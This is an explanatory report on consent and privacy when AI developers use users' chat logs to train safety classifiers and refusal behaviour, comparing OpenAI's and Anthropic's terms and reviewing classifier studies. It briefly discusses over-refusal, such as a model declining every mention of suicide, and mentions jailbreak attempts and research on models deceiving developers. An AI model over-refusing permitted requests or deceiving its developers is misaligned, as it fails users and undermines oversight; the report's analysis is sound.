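# Consent and Ethics in Using Chat Logs to Train AI Safety Systems

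## Chat logs, safety systems and the people affected

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep records of what people type and what the chatbot replies. For safety, they use some of these records to teach the chatbot which requests to decline and to build software that looks for suicidal users, fraud or attempts to make weapons. This raises questions of consent and privacy because the conversations relevant to safety include people's symptoms, confessions and plans, and employees and contractors read some of them.

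*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. Many people bring medical and financial matters to a chatbot, according to *AI chatbots and privacy* (ABC News, 2026). AI developers commonly train on what users write. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six US developers. All six feed user inputs back into their models, according to Stanford (2025), and their privacy documents are often unclear.

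### What a chat log contains

A chat log is the stored record of a user's prompts and uploaded files and the model's replies. OpenAI lists prompts, responses, images and files among the content it may use to improve its models. Anthropic may use the entire conversation for training, along with the user's style and preference settings, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied that content into the chat. Using whole conversations matters for privacy because a chat that begins with a work email may later include a medical diagnosis.

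Chat logs also include more than typed conversation. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies, reproduces the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's definition of a user's "Inputs" includes coding sessions, tasks that Claude carries out for the user, and material that Claude fetches from services the user has connected. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though the chat does not appear in the user's history and is not used for training. Business accounts usually have stricter terms, so the difficult cases mostly concern personal accounts.

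### Refusal training and classifiers

A safety system is anything a developer builds to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. Developers use chat logs mainly for two kinds, refusal training and classifiers.

Refusal training changes the chatbot itself, teaching it to decline harmful requests, or answer them safely, without declining harmless ones. A developer first trains a language model on a very large amount of text until it predicts the next word well. The model can then write fluently, but it has no reliable rule about what to decline. Refusal training is part of the next stage, which Anthropic and others call post-training. In this stage, the model generates several replies to a prompt, people rate them for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and the developer adjusts the model towards the replies the raters preferred.

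The condition about harmless requests is hard to meet. A model that declined every mention of suicide would fail both the person looking for help and the nurse writing a prevention leaflet. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to handle such conversations with nuance rather than refuse them outright (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and respond cautiously to the rest, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls safe completion. Specialists provide some of the training material. More than 170 clinicians supported the work behind OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), some by writing ideal replies to mental health prompts and others by rating the model's replies.

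A classifier is a model that scores text for a category such as self-harm or weapons. It usually runs alongside the chatbot without taking part in the conversation. It flags any text that scores above a threshold the developer picks. If the threshold is too low, the classifier flags harmless chats, and if it is too high, the classifier misses real danger. OpenAI has acknowledged cases in which content it should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

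When the content a classifier screens for is rare, most of its flags can be false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or five in 10,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (both rates are hypothetical). Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag four or five correctly and about 100 wrongly, so more than 95% of its flags would be mistakes. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

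A flagged conversation is one that an automated system or a person has marked as possibly breaking the provider's rules. Companies also flag chats that only suggest someone may need help. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier, for example, flags fiction on the subject as well as apparent suicidal thoughts, so a flag is weak evidence about the person who wrote the text.

### Four uses of the same conversation

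"Using chats for safety" can mean any of four things.

A provider can scan a conversation as it happens. When Anthropic's self-harm classifier finds a match, a banner appears with helplines and other places to seek support. Classifiers for other harms run at the same time, and a match can add instructions to the chatbot's prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Providers can do all this without keeping the text after the chat ends, though they may still keep some record of it. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs, which it keeps for a limited time so that ChatGPT can consider them in later chats when a serious safety concern arises.

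A provider can also enforce its rules against an account, but it has to know whose conversation is involved. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may warn the user or close the account. It also disables accounts that it confirms belong to people under 18.

When chat logs are used to train a separate classifier, each conversation becomes an example with a label, such as "real risk" or "false alarm", and the writer's identity adds little or nothing to the example's value. The trained classifier normally outputs a score or a category, so it has few ways to reproduce its training data.

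Developers also use chat logs to train the chatbot itself. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Training a chatbot includes refusal training, but also a great deal that has no connection to safety, such as training it to write better code or use a more agreeable tone. The finished model writes for millions of strangers, and developers try to make it less likely to reproduce its training material through steps such as deleting duplicate passages.

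Permission for one of these uses need not cover the others, because each affects the user differently. Scanning may help her the same day. Enforcement may lead to action against her, and it requires her identity. Training mostly benefits other people later, requires a stored copy and often a human reader, and is very hard to undo. A user could welcome the helpline banner but object to a contractor reading the chat. She could also agree to her words being used to train a classifier but not a model that generates text. OpenAI's rules for staff and contractors make some of these distinctions. Staff and contractors may look at user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or improve the models, but a user's opt-out applies only to improving the models.

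The four uses are harder to separate within a company. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models, either prompted or trained further for the job, so training a classifier and training a chatbot can mean adjusting closely related models. Anthropic also notes that the same training material may be used at more than one stage. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, since replaced, one flag could lead to three of the four uses. The company separated flagged text from the user's ID and then trained both classifiers and "internal generative models" on it, while reserving the right to re-identify the text if it needed to act against the user.

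### An invented conversation

The case that follows is invented, and so is the provider, since companies' terms differ. A woman uses a chatbot through a personal account. Some months ago she opted out of training, which means that she switched off the setting that lets the provider train on her chats. One night she writes that she has been thinking about killing herself. She names her sister, who has been through the same illness, the clinic that treats her, and her employer, who knows nothing about it. A classifier flags the chat. The conversation may then pass through these stages:

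1. The provider's terms, which she accepted when she opened the account, determine what it may do with her words.
2. The classifier's flag brings up a helpline banner and marks the chat for possible further use.
3. The provider stores the chat, perhaps for longer than it would store an ordinary one.
4. Software removes or replaces identifying details, such as the names of her sister, clinic and employer.
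5. A reviewer reads what is left and labels it.
6. The labelled text becomes training material for a classifier, for the chatbot's refusal training, or for both.
7. The provider eventually deletes the stored copy, while the models that learned from it stay in use.

Few flagged chats are likely to be used for training. Her opt-out does not guarantee that this one will be excluded, because some providers keep a safety exception that lets them train on flagged conversations even after the user has opted out. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* contains one. It does not explain whether a flag that only brings up a helpline banner triggers the exception, which matters a good deal for a user like her. The type of flag also affects storage. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a chat for up to two years, and the classifier's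 scores for up to seven, if its automated systems flag the chat as breaking its usage rules.

### Who has something at stake

The user has the most obvious interest. If her chat leaks, or someone at the provider recognises her, she could lose her job or her standing with people she knows. Even well-meant attention from the provider can be unwelcome. Anthropic allows itself to share personal data with the authorities or other third parties where it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. A user who suspects this may stop writing candidly, or stop writing at all. She also has little way to check what happens to her words. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, told ABC News that outsiders do not really know what companies remove from training data or how they clean it.

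Her sister never opened an account, accepted any terms or saw a privacy setting, but her illness is now in the log too. Anthropic acknowledges that it may incidentally process personal data about people who do not use its services, and it accepts requests from them, but the sister would have to know about the conversation to make one. The policy that ConductAtlas reproduces makes the user responsible for having the right to submit the information, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to stop and ask a relative's permission. The sister's main protection is the removal of names, and in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI commits to removing personal identifiers from training sets only "wherever possible".

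A reviewer is an employee or contractor who reads, rates or labels conversations. Cox found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to criticise the replies. Much of the work Cox describes is meant to improve answers in general, for instance by making ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it conceded to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Reviewers can harm a user by recognising her or talking about her. Reading the worst material as part of their job can also harm the reviewers.

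The people affected also include those whom a better safety system would protect, such as the next user in the same state, perhaps this same woman a month later, and the targets of fraud or violence that a chatbot might otherwise assist. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI both set the standard and measured the result, but even a much smaller improvement would matter to many people. Nobody can identify most of them in advance, so they are easy to overlook when the argument is about one person's privacy.

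The provider wants to prevent deaths, but it also wants to stay out of court. OpenAI reports that a court has brought a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT together in a single California proceeding. As King and colleagues point out, the provider also has commercial reasons to want good training data. A conversation that helps with safety may also help with the product, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose led a company to keep it. The company also sets the threshold for flagging a conversation and writes the exception that a flag triggers.

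The conversations most useful for safety training are often the ones people would least want anyone to read. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds across 900 million users, about 1.35 million people have such conversations each week. A random sample of a thousand users would include only one or two of them, so a developer who wants to learn how people in crisis write has to search for their chats.

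Synthetic data (examples written by a model) fill part of the gap. OpenAI increasingly uses them where real data are sparse, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, and Anthropic has built some of its suicide and self-harm tests from synthetic prompts. For a harder test, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button. Newer models took over partway through chats in which older models had sometimes responded badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these chats, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

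Training on the chats that a classifier missed would probably improve it even more, but finding them means searching conversations that were never flagged. In the invented case, the woman's message is valuable for the way she works up to the subject and for what she writes about her sister and her job, which are the parts she would most want to keep from a stranger.

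## How real conversations train refusals and classifiers

Developers build a classifier in a loop. They sample conversations, use software to pick out the likely cases, have people label those cases against a written policy, train the model on the labels and test it on traffic it has not seen. Then they repeat the process, using the improved model to pick the cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), one of the most detailed public accounts, describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The models have changed a great deal since then, but the reasons for each step still apply.

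### From a sample to a trained classifier

OpenAI began with a large random sample of the text passing through its models, masked possible personal identifiers, and ran its latest classifier on the sample. Only 0.04% of prompts included self-harm content.

OpenAI therefore narrowed the sample using active learning, in which the current model helps choose which examples people will label next. It chose some texts at random, so that the training set would still somewhat resemble ordinary traffic. It chose others because they scored above a threshold for some category, or because they scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. It then weighted the selection for variety, so that a group of texts 100 times larger than another received only ten times the weight.

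This kind of selection favours ambiguous conversations as well as plainly harmful ones. The woman in the invented case works up to her subject slowly, so her chat might well get a middling score, which would make it a good candidate for labelling.

Labellers then compared each text with a written policy. OpenAI's policy had five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), several of them divided by severity. It also listed what did not count, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted to comment on it. Vague instructions produced inconsistent labels, so the team met regularly to discuss cases where outside labellers and internal auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions.

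Most texts are harmless, so a labeller who marked everything as safe would agree with the auditor on almost all of a random sample. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. The team also split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and used it to look for doubtful labels in the other. If more than 30% of the doubtful labels it audited were wrong, people relabelled all of them. These checks improve the data, but several people may read the same conversation as a result.

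Careful labellers still disagree, especially about the conversations that active learning tends to select. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel prompts with classifier scores between 0.35 and 0.65 from a publicly available safety dataset. The new labels matched the old ones on only 72% of the prompts. Whether a request is harmful often depends on what the writer wants, which the labeller has to guess from the text.

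In training, the developer adjusts a language model until its scores match the labels. OpenAI started from a small GPT model and gave it a separate output for each of eight categories. Markov and colleagues found that some of the passages driving the scores were long and close to the original example, which hinted that the model had memorised training samples. Even a classifier, which outputs only scores, may therefore retain traces of individual texts.

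The developer then tests the classifier on traffic not used in training. OpenAI held back about 5,500 samples from its own service for this purpose. It did not publish its production test data, for privacy and legal reasons, and instead used public data to compare its classifier with a competitor's. Withholding the data protected users, but outsiders could not check how well the classifier worked on real traffic.

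Testing reveals errors that take further rounds of adjustment to correct. OpenAI's staff found that the hash sign raised a text's hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Tuning continues after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, from August 2026, describes repeated changes to reduce both false alarms and missed cases in a classifier that diverts risky biology requests to a less capable model.

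### Refusal training also needs a better answer

A classifier can learn from the label "self-harm" alone, but to train a chatbot, someone must also write a good reply or choose one from several. The written policy therefore has to cover what makes a reply good or bad. For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations that described both ideal and undesired replies.

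OpenAI also worked in a loop. It listed the types of harm, measured them using tests, user research and data from real conversations, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. It then retrained the model, changed the product and measured again. The clinicians who wrote and rated replies came from a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new and earlier models. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, so the "better answer" a model learns partly reflects the judgement of one expert or of the company.

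OpenAI published these estimates and results:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good replies in automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

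The rows use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the live-traffic and automated figures compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. OpenAI cautions that its estimates of how many people show signs of crisis may change substantially as its methods improve.

The automated scores probably overstate how much the update improved the model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. So the old model was bound to score low, and a different model might have scored somewhat higher even without better training. On the older test for self-harm intent, the score rose only from 0.874 to 0.933, and on extremism it fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because people with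 relevant training judged the replies.

Even so, the results are evidence only for the process as a whole. OpenAI did not train a comparison model without data from real conversations, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the users' chats contributed and how much the clinicians' work did.

### What real traffic adds

Classifiers offer a cleaner test because researchers can train the same model on different data. Markov and colleagues trained one version on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on both sets plus 60,000 labelled samples from OpenAI's traffic. They then tested all three on real traffic.

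The score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. For self-harm, the public data gave a score of 0.063, the synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and the real samples raised it to 0.621. For hateful content, the scores were 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843. The real samples raised the violence score less, from 0.532 to 0.640.

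This is strong evidence that real traffic helped OpenAI in 2022, particularly with self-harm, but weaker evidence that nothing else would have worked. The third version had more data overall, and its extra samples came from the same source as the test. The synthetic examples were also made with the methods of the time, and the team had designed many of them to correct biased hate scores, so they were unlikely to help much with self-harm.

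In a further experiment, the team gave the model trained on public data another 100,000 unlabeled samples of real traffic, using a technique that pushes a model to represent public text and real traffic in similar ways. The self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281, still well short of 0.621, but nobody had to read and label the added samples. This matters for privacy because some of the benefit of real conversations may be available without human readers, although the provider still has to store and process the text.

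Markov and colleagues also measured what active learning contributes. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 samples of real traffic and chose about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning fell into an undesired category, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. For self-harm, the rates were 1.85% and 0.09%. Without active learning, a provider would need many more readers to find the same number of cases.

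The second classic study, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public online demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in the spring of 2023. The site told users that it collected their conversations and might distribute them under an open licence. The researchers removed the personal information they could find, and because some might remain, they labelled the prompts themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers. They judged 7.1% of the prompts toxic.

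Existing detectors either missed most of the toxic prompts or mostly flagged harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool found 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Perspective, a widely used tool for moderating online comments, found 2.7%. HateBERT, a research model, found 77.3%, but only about 6% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Many of these detectors were trained on social media, where people state their views directly, but chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. Some also write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

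Lin and colleagues then trained the same small model on different datasets and compared F1 scores, which balance precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. The model scored 72.1 when trained on half of the ToxicChat prompts and tested on the other half. It scored 42.7 when trained on a combination of six older datasets, and 51.6 when trained on the best single older dataset, which covered abuse directed at conversational AI. Data from a similar setting therefore helped, even though it came from different systems.

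ToxicChat had an advantage in this comparison because the same people had labelled the training and test prompts, using the same definition of toxicity. OpenAI's poor result also suggests that real data are not enough, since the company had trained its moderation system partly on its own traffic and the system still missed most of what these researchers called toxic. Training data seem to help most when they match both the traffic the classifier will handle and the policy it will apply. Providers therefore have a reason to keep collecting data, because users' habits and companies' rules both change.

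### What classifiers of 2025 and 2026 train on

Recent classifiers rely much less on freshly collected chats, at least in published work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They trained classifiers on synthetic conversations that a model generated from written rules about what is allowed.

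Anthropic used real conversations after training the classifiers. It set the thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company then ran the final system on Claude's live traffic for a month without letting it act. The system flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor. Anthropic could therefore train the system without users' conversations, but it still needed them to measure how often the system would interfere with harmless requests.

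This approach may work unusually well for weapons because experts can write down much of what the classifier should block, whereas a person in distress may never mention suicide. Anthropic may also still be using flagged chats for other classifiers, despite its success with this one.

Other developers mix their sources. Astroware AI trained HaloGuard 1.0 on about 1.2 million prompts generated from a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that synthetic prompts tend to look "too clean", and that a classifier may learn to recognise the artificial style instead of the harm. The developers therefore had the generator imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of real prompts and of prompts from the training portions of public benchmarks.

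*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier trained on about 54 million samples, 45 million of them from open text datasets. Many of those datasets contained wrong labels, so the developers used another model to find and remove doubtful examples. In *GLiGuard* (2026), Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues trained a classifier on one public dataset and used GPT-4.1 to add the harm categories. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), Singh, Doshi and colleagues at NVIDIA combined public datasets with images labelled by company staff and synthetic examples of rare harms.

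These projects are a poor guide to what the largest chatbot companies do. Small firms don't have conversations on the scale of ChatGPT's, and companies that do rarely publish their training mix. There is also evidence that general-purpose tools still miss risks in what particular groups of users write. In *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.09 out of 1 on risks to young people. A model trained on synthetic dialogues and on chats that 15 young people chose to share scored 0.88, though the test was based on the researchers' own list of risks.

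Public datasets also keep old conversations in use. In 2026, Ferrao and colleagues used ToxicChat to choose between versions of their models and to test them, and HaloGuard's developers also used it for testing. A prompt that someone typed into the Vicuna demonstration in April 2023 may still be used to tune safety software, and that person has no practical way to withdraw it from every copy.

### How many flagged chats are harmful?

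A provider that trains on flagged conversations will train on many harmless ones, even if its classifier is very accurate. Suppose that 10,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce 9,000 correct flags and 99,990 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

The general formula is:

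share of flagged chats that are harmful = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of all conversations that are harmful, r is the proportion of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Case | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged chats that are harmful |
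|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8.3% |
| Catches 99% of harmful chats | 9,900 | 99,990 | 9.0% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless chats | 9,000 | 9,999 | 47.4% |
| Ten times as many harmful chats | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47.4% |

Catching more of the harmful chats barely changes the share of flags that are wrong, because so few chats are harmful. The false-alarm rate affects that share far more. Even at 0.01%, an impressively low rate, more than half of the flags in this example are wrong.

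Anthropic measured a flag rate of 0.05% of traffic, which would mean 50,000 flags in 100 million conversations. If 10,000 of the 100 million conversations were real attempts to get help with weapons and the system caught every one, four out of five flags would still be wrong.

The stage at which a system flags a conversation also matters. In an earlier version of Anthropic's design, a first classifier that used less compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. Out of 100 million conversations, the first stage would flag about 10 million. A clause allowing a company to train on "flagged" conversations would affect far more people if it covered first-stage flags as well as the final decision.

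Conversations flagged by mistake may stay in the training data after people label them safe. A novelist's murder scene labelled "safe" can be more useful than an ordinary chat about cooking, because it helps a classifier learn where the boundary lies. In the 2022 experiment by Markov and colleagues, labellers judged about 60% of the samples chosen by active learning to be safe. Harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones make up 48% of HaloGuard's dataset, while harmful prompts make up 35%.

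A provider could require a person to confirm that a flagged chat is harmful before using it for training. In the starting example, reviewers would read about 11 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The rule would keep harmless chats out of the training set but expose them to reviewers. It would also remove the examples that train the classifier to avoid false alarms.

Harmful chats that the classifier missed are even harder to find. In the starting example, there are 1,000 among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain about one. Because missed chats are so rare, developers look for conversations with uncertain scores, and most of the conversations they find are from people who have done nothing wrong.

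Over time, the share of users who are wrongly flagged also rises above the error rate for a single conversation. If each harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, someone who has 300 conversations a year has about a 26% chance of at least one. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they are not, because nurses, crime writers and people with a long illness return to the same subjects. These users probably get far more than their share of false alarms.

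Some classifier errors depend on the identity a text mentions as well as its subject. Markov and colleagues reported that their classifier could give a text a higher hate score if it contained the word "gay" and a higher sexual score if it contained "her". They tried to correct this bias with balanced synthetic examples but could not eliminate it. When a classifier with this kind of bias selects training data, it sends more of the affected groups' conversations to labellers. The labels may help correct the bias, but those groups lose more privacy in the process.

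### The choice of categories

Each developer draws up its own list of harmful categories, whereas the formula assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as harmful. The choice of categories can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. The counsellors were human, so the results only suggest what would happen with chatbot conversations, but the subject matter is close to that of the invented case.

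OpenAI's system flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from one category, "Specialized Advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice. Counsellors give advice as part of their job, so Llama Guard flagged routine parts of a session. Without that category, its rate would have been roughly 3%, close to the other two.

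The extra flags did little to identify bad counselling. Kim and colleagues also tested how well each system detected replies that human annotators considered toxic or inappropriate. Llama Guard detected 34% of them, compared with 9% for OpenAI's system and 3% for ShieldGemma. But Llama Guard's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on bad and acceptable replies, was 0.51, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This implies that it also flagged about a third of the acceptable replies. The test was demanding because none of the three systems was built to judge counselling.

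A low flag rate does not prove that a classifier is accurate either. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports a test in which chatbots produced unsafe self-harm content at high rates, according to an automated rater, while three independent safety classifiers flagged between 0.06% and 4.21%. The researchers suspect that the classifiers recognise explicit content but miss subtler cases. The rater may also have been too strict, although the researchers checked it with human review.

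Whether the chat of the woman in the invented case becomes training material could depend on which categories the classifier covers. Her message might not be flagged under a policy limited to encouragement of self-harm, but a question about her medication could be flagged if the policy also covers medical advice. If the provider's safety exception applies to any flagged conversation, adding a category to the classifier widens the exception, even though the terms she accepted stay the same.

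## What providers' terms allow and what opting out stops

OpenAI and Anthropic both train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. The main difference is that Anthropic reserves the right to train on flagged conversations even after a user opts out. OpenAI claims no such general right in its current European policy, but it monitors content for misuse and does not make clear whether it trains classifiers on the chats of users who have opted out.

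The table compares the two companies' terms for personal accounts. OpenAI's terms come from its *Data controls in ChatGPT* (as of November 2026), its *Europe privacy policy* (2026, updated 24 August) and related help pages. Anthropic's come from its help pages and the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic has since issued a version dated 10 September. The main change was to its disclosures for users in South Korea, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic privacy policy*, and the safety exception remains.

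| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | On by default | Allowed unless the user opts out; new users choose at sign-up |
| Chats an opt-out covers | New conversations | New and earlier conversations, for future training |
| Flagged chats after an opt-out | No general exception; a specific one for approved cybersecurity users | Training allowed for detection, enforcement and AI safety research |
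| Feedback buttons | Rating a reply may release the entire conversation for training | Same, with storage for five years |
| Temporary chats | No training; storage for up to 30 days for safety | No use of "incognito" chats to improve Claude |
| Human access | For abuse or security investigations, support and legal matters; for model improvement unless the user opts out | Company confirms that it uses human review |
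| Deleted chats | Removed within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Removed within 30 days, unless needed for legal reasons, disputes or enforcement |
| Copies kept for training | No fixed period given | Up to five years, de-identified |
| Chats that break the rules | May be kept after deletion, with no fixed limit | Up to two years for the text, seven for classifier scores |

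### How Anthropic's safety exception grew

Anthropic's policy allowed some training for safety before the company trained on ordinary chats by default. In the version that took effect on 4 March 2024, Anthropic promised not to train on users' conversations unless the user opted in, the user reported the material to Anthropic, or the conversation was flagged for review by Trust and Safety, the team that enforces its rules. It could use flagged conversations to improve how it detected and dealt with violations, "including training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". Anthropic kept this wording in its policy of 19 February 2025, changing only the name of its usage rules.

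Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, introduced the current arrangement for ordinary chats. New users would choose whether to allow training at sign-up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window. After 8 October, users had to make a selection to continue using Claude. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions have some merit, because Anthropic did ask users, but its policy allows training on the chats of anyone who has not opted out.

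The safety exception also became wider. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed it to use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies "or advance AI safety research", even if the user had opted out. ConductAtlas's comparison of the January and July 2026 versions shows the same clause in both, apart from its numbering.

The new wording almost certainly dates from the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company's log of changes, lists two minor changes for January 2026, neither to this clause. According to the log, Anthropic postponed the autumn revision's effective date from 28 September to 8 October, but the new terms applied immediately to users who accepted them earlier.

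### What the wider wording permits

Suppose a user tries several ways of getting Claude to explain how to make a poison, and a classifier flags the conversation. Under the older clause, Anthropic could clearly use the chat to train a classifier for its Trust and Safety team. Under the current clause, it could also use the chat to train Claude to refuse such requests, to build a test for future models, or to study how people manipulate chatbots. It doesn't have to show that the resulting model will help the Trust and Safety team.

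On a plain reading, the clause still would not let Anthropic use the flagged chat simply to make Claude better at chemistry homework. But it restricts the purpose of the training, not which model is trained. If Anthropic uses the chat to improve Claude's refusals, it adjusts the same model that helps other people with their homework. The policy also does not define "AI safety research", which can cover anything from detecting fraud to testing whether a model will deceive its developers.

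The change was smaller than a comparison of the two main clauses suggests. The older clause used the word "including", so models for the Trust and Safety team were only one example of what Anthropic could train. A separate passage in the 2024 policy, described earlier, also allowed Anthropic to train "internal generative models" on flagged text. In its former notice on model training, Anthropic listed chats flagged for breaking its rules among the sources of data for its models. A careful reader of all these documents could have concluded that Anthropic might use flagged chats to train more than classifiers.

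Even so, the revision removed some grounds for a narrower reading. The main clause no longer mentions a particular team, and it now provides that Anthropic "will", rather than "may", use flagged conversations for model improvement. Users who objected to training on their chats but accepted the need for a misuse classifier lost the wording that came closest to making that distinction.

Anthropic has not updated all its documents with the new wording. In August 2026, its help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* still described the narrower use, which was training models for the Safeguards team to detect violations and enforce the rules. A user who read only that page would reasonably think the exception was about enforcement, but the policy in force allows broader use.

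Anthropic's summaries of its changes are also incomplete. In the log's September 2025 entry, it describes the training choice, the longer storage period and the collection of location data, but not that it added AI safety research to the exception. In the July 2026 entry, it tells users they can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models, but does not mention flagged chats. Anyone who relied on these summaries would have missed the exception that matters most to the woman in the invented case.

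The new wording also doesn't make clear whether a flag that only brings up a helpline banner counts. The exception covers conversations "flagged for safety review", while the two-year storage period applies to chats flagged as violating the usage rules. If Anthropic sends chats about suicidal thoughts to safety review, it could train on them under the exception even though the two-year storage period would not apply. Anthropic could resolve this by listing the types of flag that trigger each clause.

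### OpenAI's monitoring and the gap on classifiers

OpenAI says users control whether it trains on their content. Under its European policy, it uses people's content to improve its models, including their safety, if training is enabled or the user gives feedback. The 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also lets users control training on their content. A newer US version took effect on 10 September, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*.

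OpenAI treats preventing misuse as a separate purpose from training. It reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent misuse, whatever the user's training setting. Staff or contractors may open an opted-out chat to investigate abuse, but OpenAI limits this access to people who need it for their work and logs every instance.

The policy does not settle whether OpenAI may train on an opted-out chat after such an investigation. Suppose a reviewer marks an opted-out chat as a real case of fraud. The labeled chat would be a useful training example for a fraud classifier. OpenAI could argue that training the classifier is part of preventing misuse, for which its policy allows it to process user content. It could also de-identify the chat first, because the policy allows it to use de-identified information to improve its services and conduct research, and that passage does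 not mention the opt-out.

But the user has a good argument that opting out covers misuse classifiers too. OpenAI promises on its training help page that after an opt-out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models", and a classifier is a model in the ordinary sense of the word. The European policy supports this argument less because it describes the opt-out alongside the example of training "the models that power ChatGPT", which might not include a separate misuse classifier.

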